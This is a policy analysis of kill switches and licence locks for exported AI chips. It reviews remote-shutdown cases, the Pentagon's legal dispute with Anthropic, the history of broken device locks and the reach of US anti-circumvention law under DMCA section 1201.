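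Beijing probably had both industrial and security motives. Its choice of chips fits industrial policy better than security. The Financial Times reported that officials acted in September after concluding that Chinese processors, such as Huawei's, were comparable to the Nvidia chips that export rules allowed, but they then let in the far stronger H200. Security better explains the choice of users, since the August advice singled out government work and the H200 approvals went mainly to private companies. Beijing could use the back-door accusation as a respectable reason for measures that would also help its own industry. In July 2026 it denounced American chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains, so it objects to being refused the chips as well as to being controlled through them.

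### What happened with other machines

Governments have had similar worries about tractors, power equipment, buses and weapons. The evidence ranges from machines that stopped working to unconfirmed rumours.

The clearest case of a remote shutdown involved theft. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. The thieves took some as far as Chechnya, where they couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed local businessman, who also said the thieves had found consultants to try to get round the lock. Few people outside Russia objected, but the same function would let a supplier stop a lawful owner's harvesters, and a government might order it to do so.

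Chinese solar inverters gave Western governments a reason to worry that someone abroad could switch off their equipment. An inverter converts the output of solar panels into current that the grid can use. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. It didn't name the makers, and nobody showed what the devices were for. In the same report, Reuters described an incident in November 2024 in which someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye.

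Oslo's transport company, Ruter, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals, and published its findings in late 2025. Yutong, the Chinese maker of one bus, could access it over a mobile network for diagnostics and software updates, and this access included the system that controlled the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, couldn't receive updates over the air. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused its access.

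There is even less evidence for two other cases. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, had assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the switch. In March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine, Europeans began asking whether Washington could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch, and no evidence of one has emerged.

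Even without a kill switch, both machines would eventually stop being useful if their suppliers withdrew support. ASML's machines need regular servicing, and F-35 operators depend on the United States for parts, software and the data that helps the aircraft recognise threats. Withdrawing that support would take effect gradually, as would refusing to sell new chips.

The dispute over SpaceX's service to Ukraine is closer to what importing governments fear. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (October 2026) reported that the company had restricted Starlink satellite terminals at the front, slowing the drones that relied on them. Its sources were an adviser to Ukraine's president and a former adviser to the country's defence minister. The European Commission called on SpaceX to restore full service, according to The Ukrainian Tribune's *SpaceX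 must urgently restore full services for Ukraine* (2026). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that Ukraine's military had broken Starlink's terms by using a civilian network for drone strikes. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials disputed this.

Those limits ended, but weeks later Ukraine said that speed restrictions were back on Starshield, the military version of Starlink (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said a 100 mph cap was keeping Ukraine's interceptor drones from catching Russia's jet-powered ones (Bellini, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*, 2026). SpaceX said it had changed nothing. On 13 November, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons gave the company until the end of the month to explain who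 had authorised any restrictions (EconoTimes, *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits*, 2026).

On 2 December it was still unclear who had limited Ukraine's Starshield service. Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said SpaceX had told it of a technical issue, according to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026). A licence lock would leave somewhat better evidence, because an owner could show that it had applied for a licence and received none. But the owner still couldn't tell whether the cause was a fault, a company's decision or a government's order.

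| Case | Did anyone stop or limit a machine remotely? | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Deere machines from Melitopol, 2022 | Yes, after a theft | How long the locks held |
| ASML machines in Taiwan, 2024 | No | Whether a switch exists |
| Chinese solar inverters, 2024–25 | Reportedly, in one incident | What the undocumented devices were for |
| Yutong bus in Norway, 2025 | No, but the maker had the access | Any intention to use it |
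| F-35 fighters, 2025 | No | Whether a switch exists, which the Pentagon denies |
| Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine, 2026 | Yes for Starlink, by Musk's account; disputed for Starshield | Who capped Starshield, and whether on purpose |

These cases show that suppliers often have the power to stop another country's machines, sometimes without their customers having thought about it. None of the cases shows a government ordering a supplier to use that power.

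Customers could usually reduce the danger by cutting the connection. Ruter noted that it could take a Yutong bus offline by removing its SIM card, and Lithuania passed a law in 2024 to block Chinese remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations. Cutting the connection doesn't work against a licence lock, which needs no connection and stops the chip when no new licence arrives.

### The same objection in Washington

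American politicians have also worried about suppliers with too much control. During the dispute over Ukraine, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of an "enormous risk" to the United States if Musk had throttled Starshield (Carter, 2026, *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*). The Pentagon had already acted on a similar worry about Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

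Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. When Anthropic refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from sensitive military systems. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

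The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined that fear in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change Claude, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and was arguing mainly that it couldn't trust the company. On 27 August the court set the designation aside, partly because it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

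A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a broader law, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber" without updates. The majority also said Anthropic's motives didn't matter, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

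The court was deciding whether the Pentagon had enough support for its own purchasing decision, and it did not find that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Its reasoning still applies more strongly to a locked chip than to Claude, because Anthropic could influence only the next version, while a key holder could stop machines already in use. After this ruling, Washington would find it awkward to tell Malaysia or France that worrying about such a switch is unreasonable.

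The Pentagon also had a remedy that importing countries such as Malaysia lack, since they cannot compel the US government to sign a chip licence. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. A reversal would help Anthropic, but it wouldn't change what the Pentagon revealed about its preferences as a customer.

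### Whether a disclosed switch would cost sales

Advocates of chip controls can reply that buyers complain about foreign control and then buy the best product anyway. China let in the H200 six months after accusing Nvidia of building back doors. Smugglers have also found eager buyers there, and European air forces kept flying their F-35s.

In each of these cases, however, the buyer only suspected a switch or, with the smuggled chips, a switch wasn't an issue. None had to decide whether to buy a product with a working lock that the seller had disclosed. Fear of dependence can also affect new purchases before it affects equipment already in service. Portugal's defence minister said in March 2025 that the country would have to consider American unpredictability when choosing its next fighter.

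Orders, cancellations and prices would be more informative on this question than sales figures from China or Nvidia's total revenue. The sales figures can't settle it because both governments kept changing what companies could buy. Total revenue can't settle it either, because if demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell a chip that one customer rejects to another, and its revenue won't show the lost order.

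Nvidia is about to create a useful comparison by requiring "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its tracking software. Suppose their orders rise from 100 to 110 after the rule starts, while orders from similar companies outside the rule rise from 100 to 130. The estimated effect would be

(110 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −20

or a loss equal to a fifth of the original orders, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. This would measure resistance to tracking. Resistance to a shut-off would probably be greater.

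To measure how much a lock deters buyers, someone would have to sell the same chip with and without one. Under CNAS's proposal to ease exports of locked chips, buyers could get a locked chip now or an unlocked one after waiting for an export licence that might never come. How long they would wait, or how large a discount they demanded for the lock, would show how much they disliked it. Resale prices for the two versions would be another check.

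The figures would need to separate public buyers from private ones in the same country. If only ministries and state-owned companies avoided locked chips, the cause would probably be concern about sovereignty. If private companies avoided them just as much without instructions from their government, ordinary worries about ownership and reliability would be the more likely explanation. In that case, giving their government a share of the keys might not change their minds.

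## How long device locks have held against their owners

How much a lock bothers buyers depends partly on whether they can remove it. Companies have sold locked devices for decades to people who wanted them unlocked, and nearly all of the best-known locks have publicly failed, some within weeks and one after more than twelve years. The closest precedent for a lock on AI chips is Nvidia's restriction of its own graphics cards in 2021 and 2022.

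### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because miners wanted them for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid users for performing huge numbers of calculations. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the speed of those calculations, called the "hash rate", by about half. Games would run normally. Miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs.

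The limiter depended on the driver, the software through which a computer operates the card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* called the limit "unhackable", but AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) warned that miners would have to defeat only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March Nvidia itself had mistakenly released a developer driver without the complete limiter, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which had no expiry date. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, though some of the limiter's other checks still worked. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted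 card at about $5 a day.

Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake on cards it had already sold, so it changed the ones it hadn't yet shipped. From mid-May, new RTX 3060s would not work with the faulty driver (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*). Nvidia also extended the limiter to newly made versions of three higher-priced models, which would start shipping in late May with "Lite Hash Rate" on the box (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*).

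Miners overcame this second attempt gradually. On 15 August TechPowerUp (2021) reported that they could get 68–70% of full speed instead of 50%, recovering about two-fifths of what Nvidia had withheld. On 7 May 2022, almost a year after the extended limiter began shipping, the mining company NiceHash announced that it had restored full speed (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate*, 2022). Two newer cards had a revised limiter, and NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their speed as well (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*). NiceHash kept its method secret and offered the unlock only through its own software (Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*), so miners who wanted the extra speed had to become its customers.

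In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for firmware, and demanded that the company remove its cryptomining limiter (Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022)). Nvidia kept the limiter until October, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. When PC Gamer tested the driver that removed it on a similar currency, a card's speed rose from 75 million to 103 million calculations a second, but mining no longer made money at either speed (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022)).

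The limiter still partly worked for much of the mining boom, and a lock has to last only as long as the thing it protects matters. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every ten months, so if a lock kept smuggled chips idle for a year, their share of that total would fall to 44% of its initial level. That delay would be useful, but much less than advocates of a shut-off want.

The mistake of March 2021 could happen with any lock implemented in firmware, including Petrie's simpler licence lock. If the chipmaker signed one firmware version without the lock, every chip that accepted that version could run without restriction, and an owner could keep that version permanently.

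### Consoles, phones and trains

Console makers often sell the machine cheaply and earn their money from games, so they lock it to block unlicensed games. Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, was unusual because owners could install Linux, a free operating system, and use the console as an ordinary computer. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles.

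In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone from its carrier, announced that he had partly defeated the PlayStation 3's protections. On 1 April Sony released an update that removed the option to run Linux, citing security. Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose online play and the ability to run some new games. That December a group called fail0verflow publicly demonstrated that it had defeated the console's security, and said it wanted Linux back. Within days Hotz published his own method of breaking it.

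Sony sued Hotz and others in January 2011, in a case known as *Sony v. Hotz*. A federal court in California ordered him to stop distributing his work, and the case was settled that spring. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on tampering with Sony's products, so the court never decided whether he had been entitled to unlock his own console. In April, activists calling themselves Anonymous attacked Sony's websites in protest. Later that month, intruders stole data from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, although nobody has shown publicly that the lawsuit was the reason. Sony blocked the jailbreak on consoles that installed its new firmware. In 2018 it agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a class action by owners who had lost the ability to run Linux.

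Nintendo's Switch is a closer comparison in one respect, because Nvidia designed its processor. The console went on sale in March 2017, and in April 2018 researchers published a way to break its lock that no software update could fix. Nintendo began selling consoles with a corrected chip that summer, but people already owned millions of the older ones.

The lock on Microsoft's Xbox One held the longest. Microsoft's director of operating-system security called the console, released in November 2013, "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to Woods in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) dates the first public defeat to March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a hack at a conference. The hack is very hard to carry out and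 works only on the original 2013 model, but Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update (Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026)). Microsoft stopped making that model years ago.

Apple sold the first iPhone in June 2007 with no way to install other companies' apps, and hobbyists got around the restriction within weeks, a practice called jailbreaking. For years, Apple fixed each break and hobbyists found another. Jailbreaking peaked in February 2013, when owners jailbroke nearly seven million devices in four days, according to Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main app store for jailbroken phones. By 2017 some of the largest suppliers of software for jailbroken phones were closing, and Freeman stopped taking payments through Cydia at the end of 2018.

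The lock on some Polish trains was different because the buyers hadn't known about it. In 2022, trains that the manufacturer Newag had sold to the Lower Silesian Railways wouldn't start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. The dispute eventually involved 11 trains, according to Railway Technology. More than half of the railway's trains were out of service, and SPS, which faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day, hired three engineers from a group called Dragon Sector (RAILTARGET). According to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, the engineers got the trains running after two months of analysis and concluded that someone had deliberately programmed the trains to lock up after Newag's competitors serviced them.

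Poland's national computer emergency team found the analysis trustworthy, but Newag denied that its source code contained any such locks and suggested that competitors had tampered with the software. It then sued SPS and the engineers for almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Newag stated in its claim that the defendants had installed no modified software, as Woźniak (2024) pointed out in *Newag admits*. If that is right, the engineers can't have added the locks. In a white paper giving its chronology, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), Newag accuses the engineers of knowingly infringing its copyright and of endangering railways by explaining their work in public.

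The engineers had told government officials, including the prime minister, in May 2023, and went public when little happened (Gizmodo). They then received strong sympathy. Members of parliament questioned Newag's representatives at committee meetings, and 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* presented the story as a triumph of repair. Newag doesn't seem to have lost much business over the scandal. In January 2026 the region of Lesser Poland ordered seven more trains from the same family for 382.6 million złoty, under an agreement signed after the scandal broke (Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026)).

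| Lock | Who wanted it open | Time until a public defeat | What the maker did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | Linux users, hobbyists, pirates | About four years | Issued new firmware and sued |
| iPhone, 2007 | Owners who wanted apps and features | Weeks | Repaired each break and opened an app store |
| Xbox One, 2013 | Few people with a strong reason | Over 12 years, for the first model | Couldn't repair it by update |
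| Nintendo Switch, 2017 | Hobbyists, pirates | Under 14 months | Corrected the chip in new consoles |
| Nvidia's limiter, February 2021 | Ethereum miners | Under three weeks, by Nvidia's own mistake | Changed new cards |
| Nvidia's extended limiter, May 2021 | Ethereum miners | Under three months in part, almost a year in full | Dropped it once Ethereum mining had ended |
| Newag trains, 2022 | The railway and its repairer | Two months from the start of analysis | Denied the locks and sued |

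The table lists famous cases and leaves out locks that nobody bothered to attack. It also leaves out secret defeats. Someone who gets into a device may gain more by keeping quiet, so each figure is the longest the lock can have held.

### How jailbreaking communities work

Few people who use a jailbreak could have made one. On the iPhone, a handful of specialists looked for flaws, and other programmers turned these into tools ordinary owners could run. Freeman's store distributed add-ons from hundreds of developers, and volunteers answered questions and warned people against updates that would restore the lock. The specialists often kept a flaw secret until Apple had released a major new version, because Apple would fix the flaw soon after they published it.

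Some of the people who broke these locks wanted a feature that Apple didn't offer, or to use a phone on another network, while others enjoyed the puzzle and the fame. A few earned a living from it. Many users wanted free games, which embarrassed the specialists. The specialists tended to insist that owning a device entitled you to run your own software on it, and that piracy was a separate matter. Hotz and fail0verflow both said they opposed piracy, but pirates used what they published.

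iPhone jailbreakers sometimes enforced a norm against piracy. In December 2013 a leading team released a jailbreak that installed a Chinese app store for users in China, under a deal with the company behind the store. Other jailbreakers found pirated apps in it and objected furiously, and the team removed the store within days. But AI chip smugglers and intelligence agencies wouldn't care about their reputation among hobbyists, so this kind of pressure wouldn't restrain them.

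Jailbreaking declined largely because Apple gave users much of what they had wanted. It opened its own app store in 2008, hired several prominent jailbreakers, and later added features that had first appeared on jailbroken phones. Freeman told the magazine Motherboard in 2017 that jailbreaking used to give people features that were almost the reason to own the phone, but now gave them minor modifications. Legal fear is a poor explanation for the decline, because an American copyright exemption covered phone jailbreaking from 2010.

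Better security also mattered, as did the money offered for flaws. In 2015 a company that buys undisclosed flaws offered $1 million for a way into the latest iPhones, and Apple's own top reward reached $2 million in 2025. Someone who gave a flaw to hobbyists could now be giving up a large payment.

Microsoft removed much of the motive for attacking the Xbox One by letting owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode from 2016. Makers of AI chips have less scope for such a concession, because someone holding a diverted chip wants to use the whole chip at full speed, which is what the lock is meant to prevent.

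### Why some locks last

The value of breaking a lock explains fairly well how long each one held. A miner with a thousand cards stood to gain thousands of dollars a day, and the Polish workshop was paying penalties every day that it failed. An Xbox One owner who pirated ten $60 games would save $600, and could play many of the same games on a PC anyway. The PlayStation 3 fits less well, because pirates wanted to break its lock from the start and it still held for four years. It is also unclear how much of the Xbox One lock's long life came from low demand and how much from good engineering.

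For AI chips the value would be very high. Suppose a diverted chip could earn $2 an hour after running costs, or $48 a day. A cluster of 10,000 would earn $480,000 a day. If it cost $20 million to discover how to defeat the lock and another $2,000 to free each chip, the total would be $40 million, which the cluster would earn back in

$40 million ÷ $480,000 = 83 days

A chip with two years of useful life left would earn about $35,000, so unlocking each chip would have to cost roughly $33,000 to make the attack unprofitable. Petrie's goal of making tampering too costly at scale is reasonable, but no published test shows that any lock brings the cost per chip close to that figure.

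Whether one break opens every device affects what happens after a defeat more than how soon it comes. Nvidia's faulty driver spread as easily as any other file, but defeating the Xbox One requires skilled work on each console, so most owners will never attempt it. Petrie's redundant blocks are meant to make AI chips require similar work on each chip. But data centres already employ technicians and install chips by the thousand, so such work might be routine there.

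Dependence on the maker's updates is a weaker protection than it looks. It worked reasonably well on phones, because people wanted the newest software and each update could restore the lock. But miners could keep using an old driver as long as mining with it was profitable. AI developers rely heavily on Nvidia's software, and a company that stopped updating it would gradually fall behind in speed and support for new methods. Still, an isolated cluster can do useful work with last year's software, and a state could pay its own programmers to maintain it.

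A grievance among lawful owners helped to open the PlayStation 3 and the trains. fail0verflow argued that Sony's console had lasted so long because the people most capable of opening it already had Linux. The timing gives this some support, though Hotz announced his first success before Sony took Linux away from existing consoles. (Sony had already left it out of a new model in 2009.)

Owners clearly don't need a grievance to break a lock. Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold and, from May, labelled the restricted models. Sophos reported that owners disagreed about whether the limiter was fair, and miners defeated it anyway because it cost them money. But if a government added a firmware lock to AI chips already in use, it would give companies with excellent engineers the same grievance that Sony gave its customers. Smugglers could also use anything those engineers published.

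AI chips differ from these devices in two ways. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and belong to relatively few owners, so hobbyists can't easily buy a few to experiment on and ruin, and public defeats may therefore come late. The most likely attackers are also much stronger, since a government could buy hundreds of chips, keep a laboratory working for years, and try to steal the designs or signing keys. Lapsus$, a hacking group rather than a government, obtained Nvidia's firmware code, and a London jury later found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* (2022) still treated the theft as a national-security disaster because of what the files contained.

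In 2025 academic researchers defeated attestation on current server hardware that they had physical access to. A data centre's owner always has that access, so a signed report from a chip is most reliable when the owner has no wish to falsify it.

AI has also made attacks easier. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions without its designers' plans, used to take a lot of work. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that had taken volunteer teams years. A central site for the hobby announced it was closing because AI had ruined the community side of the work.

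This affects some locks more than others. In the example above, if AI cut the cost of discovery from $20 million to $2 million, the cluster would earn back its costs in 46 days instead of 83. The time wouldn't fall further because AI does little to reduce the physical work on each chip. Breaking a lock made only of firmware takes no such work, so AI weakens that kind of lock most. Chipmakers can use the same models to find flaws before a chip goes on sale, but they can't fix a flaw in the silicon afterward.

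Based on this record, a firmware lock on AI chips would probably fail, at least partly, within a year or two of well-funded people trying to open it. A lock built into the silicon could last much longer against smugglers. The history of consoles and phones gives no reason to be confident that a silicon lock would keep out a determined state, because no state is known to have needed to open console or phone locks at scale.

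### Evidence that would settle it

An open trial would be the most useful evidence. A chipmaker could give locked chips to several independent laboratories, allow them unlimited physical access for a year or more, and pay a large reward for success. The laboratories would report how long they took and what it would cost to unlock the thousandth chip, but keep the method confidential until the chipmaker had responded. The cost of the thousandth chip matters more than that of the first, because one expensive success would not contradict Petrie's claims. The reward would also have to reflect what an attacker could gain. At $480,000 a day, the hypothetical cluster would earn $2 million, Apple's top reward, in a little over four days.

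Even if nobody claimed a reward for breaking the lock, a state might have broken it, since states have no reason to collect. Black-market prices could show whether states or their suppliers had succeeded. If a diverted chip with a working lock were useless, it should sell for little more than scrap, while an unlocked chip of the same model would sell for the full price. If that gap shrank to a few thousand dollars, buyers would evidently know how to open the lock for about that much, even if nobody had announced it.

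## What anti-circumvention law would and would not reach

Since most well-known device locks have eventually failed, a lock on AI chips might need legal protection. Anti-circumvention law punishes people who break digital locks or supply the tools for breaking them. The main US example is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to protect films, music and software from copying. Section 1201 covers a lock only if it protects a copyrighted work, and a lock that stops an AI chip from computing may not protect one.

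### What section 1201 forbids

The statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reprints, contains three bans:

- Nobody may circumvent an access control, meaning a lock that people must pass to reach a copyrighted work.
- Nobody may make, import, sell or otherwise traffic in tools or services for circumventing access controls.
- Nobody may traffic in tools or services for circumventing copy controls, which stop people from copying a work they can already open.

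A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. The ban also covers services, so an engineer who unlocked chips for a data centre could break the law without selling anything physical.

A lock doesn't have to be strong to qualify for protection under section 1201. In normal operation, it must require some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can access the work. Circumvention means bypassing, removing or disabling the lock "without the authority of the copyright owner", which is a problem if a regulator holds the key to a chip lock. If Nvidia owned the copyright in the firmware and let a customer bypass the lock, the customer wouldn't be circumventing it under section 1201, even if the Commerce Department had refused the chip a licence.

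Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses and the violator's profits, or choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. For the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 diverted chips, the most a court could award in fixed damages is

10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

which the cluster would earn in 52 days. Wilful violation for commercial gain is also a crime, with up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and twice as much for later ones.

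Four of the statute's permanent exceptions could matter for chips. US government agencies and their contractors may circumvent locks for authorised investigative, security or intelligence work. Programmers may do so to make an independent program work with an existing one. Encryption researchers may do so if they obtained their copy of the work lawfully and first tried to get permission. Security testers need permission from the owner or operator of the computer, so a chip's lawful owner could approve a test even if Nvidia objected. The privacy exception covers only information about a person's online activities, so it wouldn't let a company disable a location check on its chips.

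### Exemptions that free the act but not the tools

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is hindering, or probably will hinder, lawful uses of a particular class of works.

The Librarian of Congress let owners unlock phones for use on other networks in 2006 and jailbreak them in 2010. Exemptions for vehicles, including tractors, followed in 2015, and for consumer devices in general in 2021. The 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) renewed these exemptions and added one for food equipment in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. It also let vehicle owners read the data their vehicles produce.

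These exemptions cover only the act of circumvention. The Librarian cannot exempt the trade in tools, so owners may be allowed to break a lock even though selling them a tool to do it remains illegal. After the 2024 ruling, Elizabeth Chamberlain of the repair company iFixit said that a McDonald's franchisee could hack the restaurant's own machine but would be "out of luck" if they wanted to share the results or sell a tool (*US Copyright Office Says You Can Fix McDonald's Ice Cream Machines*). Farmers had the same problem with their tractors, and Deere promised them the dealers' tools only in the settlements.

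The closest proposal to an exemption for data-centre chips failed in 2024. iFixit and the campaign group Public Knowledge asked for the right to repair all commercial and industrial equipment, and gave enterprise IT as one of four examples. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust division supported them, while Cisco, IBM and other technology companies objected. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the Register thought four examples were too few to justify such a broad class. She added that business customers might negotiate their software licences separately, which consumers can't do.

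Even if that request had succeeded, it probably wouldn't have let owners remove a kill switch. Under the existing exemption for consumer devices, "repair" means restoring a device to its original specifications, and a chip that stops when its licence runs out is working as its maker specified. The vehicle exemption also allows lawful modification.

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says that the Register intends to renew every current exemption for which she received a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption will get a full review because of opposition to its renewal. The Office is considering ten classes of new or disputed exemptions, including one for repair that it has divided into subclasses. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December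 2026, and opponents by 22 February 2027.

### Would a chip lock count?

Firmware is a computer program, and the Copyright Office accepts that the firmware in enterprise IT equipment is a copyrightable work. So an AI chip contains something that section 1201 can protect. But a licence lock is meant to ration computing time, and copyright does not cover computation itself. American appeals courts have faced the same problem in cases about garage door openers, printers and an online game, and have disagreed about how to resolve it.

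Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose software accepted only a changing code. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the doors anyway, and Chamberlain sued it for trafficking in a circumvention tool. In August 2004 the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because the remote enabled only uses that copyright law allows (FindLaw's *The Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Techs* (2004)). The court read section 1201 as banning only access with "a reasonable relationship to the protections" of copyright (quoted in Kerr's *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*). Under this reading, someone who bought a chip and made it run after its licence expired would have a good defence, unless running the firmware itself infringed copyright, as it could if Nvidia licensed the firmware on condition that the chip had government permission.

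Two months later the Sixth Circuit decided *Lexmark v. Static Control*. Lexmark's printers rejected toner cartridges that failed an electronic check, and Static Control sold chips that let rival cartridges pass it. The court held that the check didn't control access to the printer's program, because anyone who owned the printer could read the code from its memory without passing the check. The judges compared it to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. By the same reasoning, a licence lock on a chip wouldn't count as controlling access to the firmware if the chip's owner could read the firmware without a licence.

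Both lawsuits concerned a wider worry described in the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*: that manufacturers would use digital locks to extend their control over durable goods and the markets for parts.

The Ninth Circuit's 2010 decision in *MDY v. Blizzard* is more favourable to lock makers. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded Blizzard's software for detecting such programs. The court rejected the *Chamberlain* reading and held that breaking an access control is illegal even if it is unconnected to infringement. This precedent matters most for Nvidia because it is based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

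Even so, *MDY* might not cover a chip lock. Blizzard won only on the live game world, which players could reach only while the detection software let them stay connected. It lost on the game's code and individual images and sounds, because players already had those on their computers. A running AI chip has no obvious equivalent of the live game world, because it produces the results of its owner's calculations, which don't belong to Nvidia.

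A chipmaker could improve its legal position by encrypting essential firmware so that it stayed unreadable until the chip received a valid licence. The licence would then control access to a copyrighted program as well as to computing time.

| Type of lock | *Chamberlain* | *Lexmark* | *MDY* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware that halts the chip but stays readable | Not covered, unless running it infringes | Not covered | Probably not covered |
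| Firmware that stays encrypted without a licence | Not covered, unless running it infringes | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Security blocks in the silicon, with no program behind them | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Petrie's embedded security blocks resist tampering best but get the least help from copyright law. American law protects chip layouts, but a security block doesn't stop anyone from seeing the layout. A firmware lock has a better claim to legal protection, though attackers would probably defeat it sooner.

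### The free-speech challenge

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, tried to have section 1201 struck down. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included working code, and Huang wanted to sell a device for editing and saving high-definition video. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the law for them while their case continued. It held that the law regulates what code does when someone runs it, and that any effect on expression is incidental. By then the government had accepted that Green's book would be legal.

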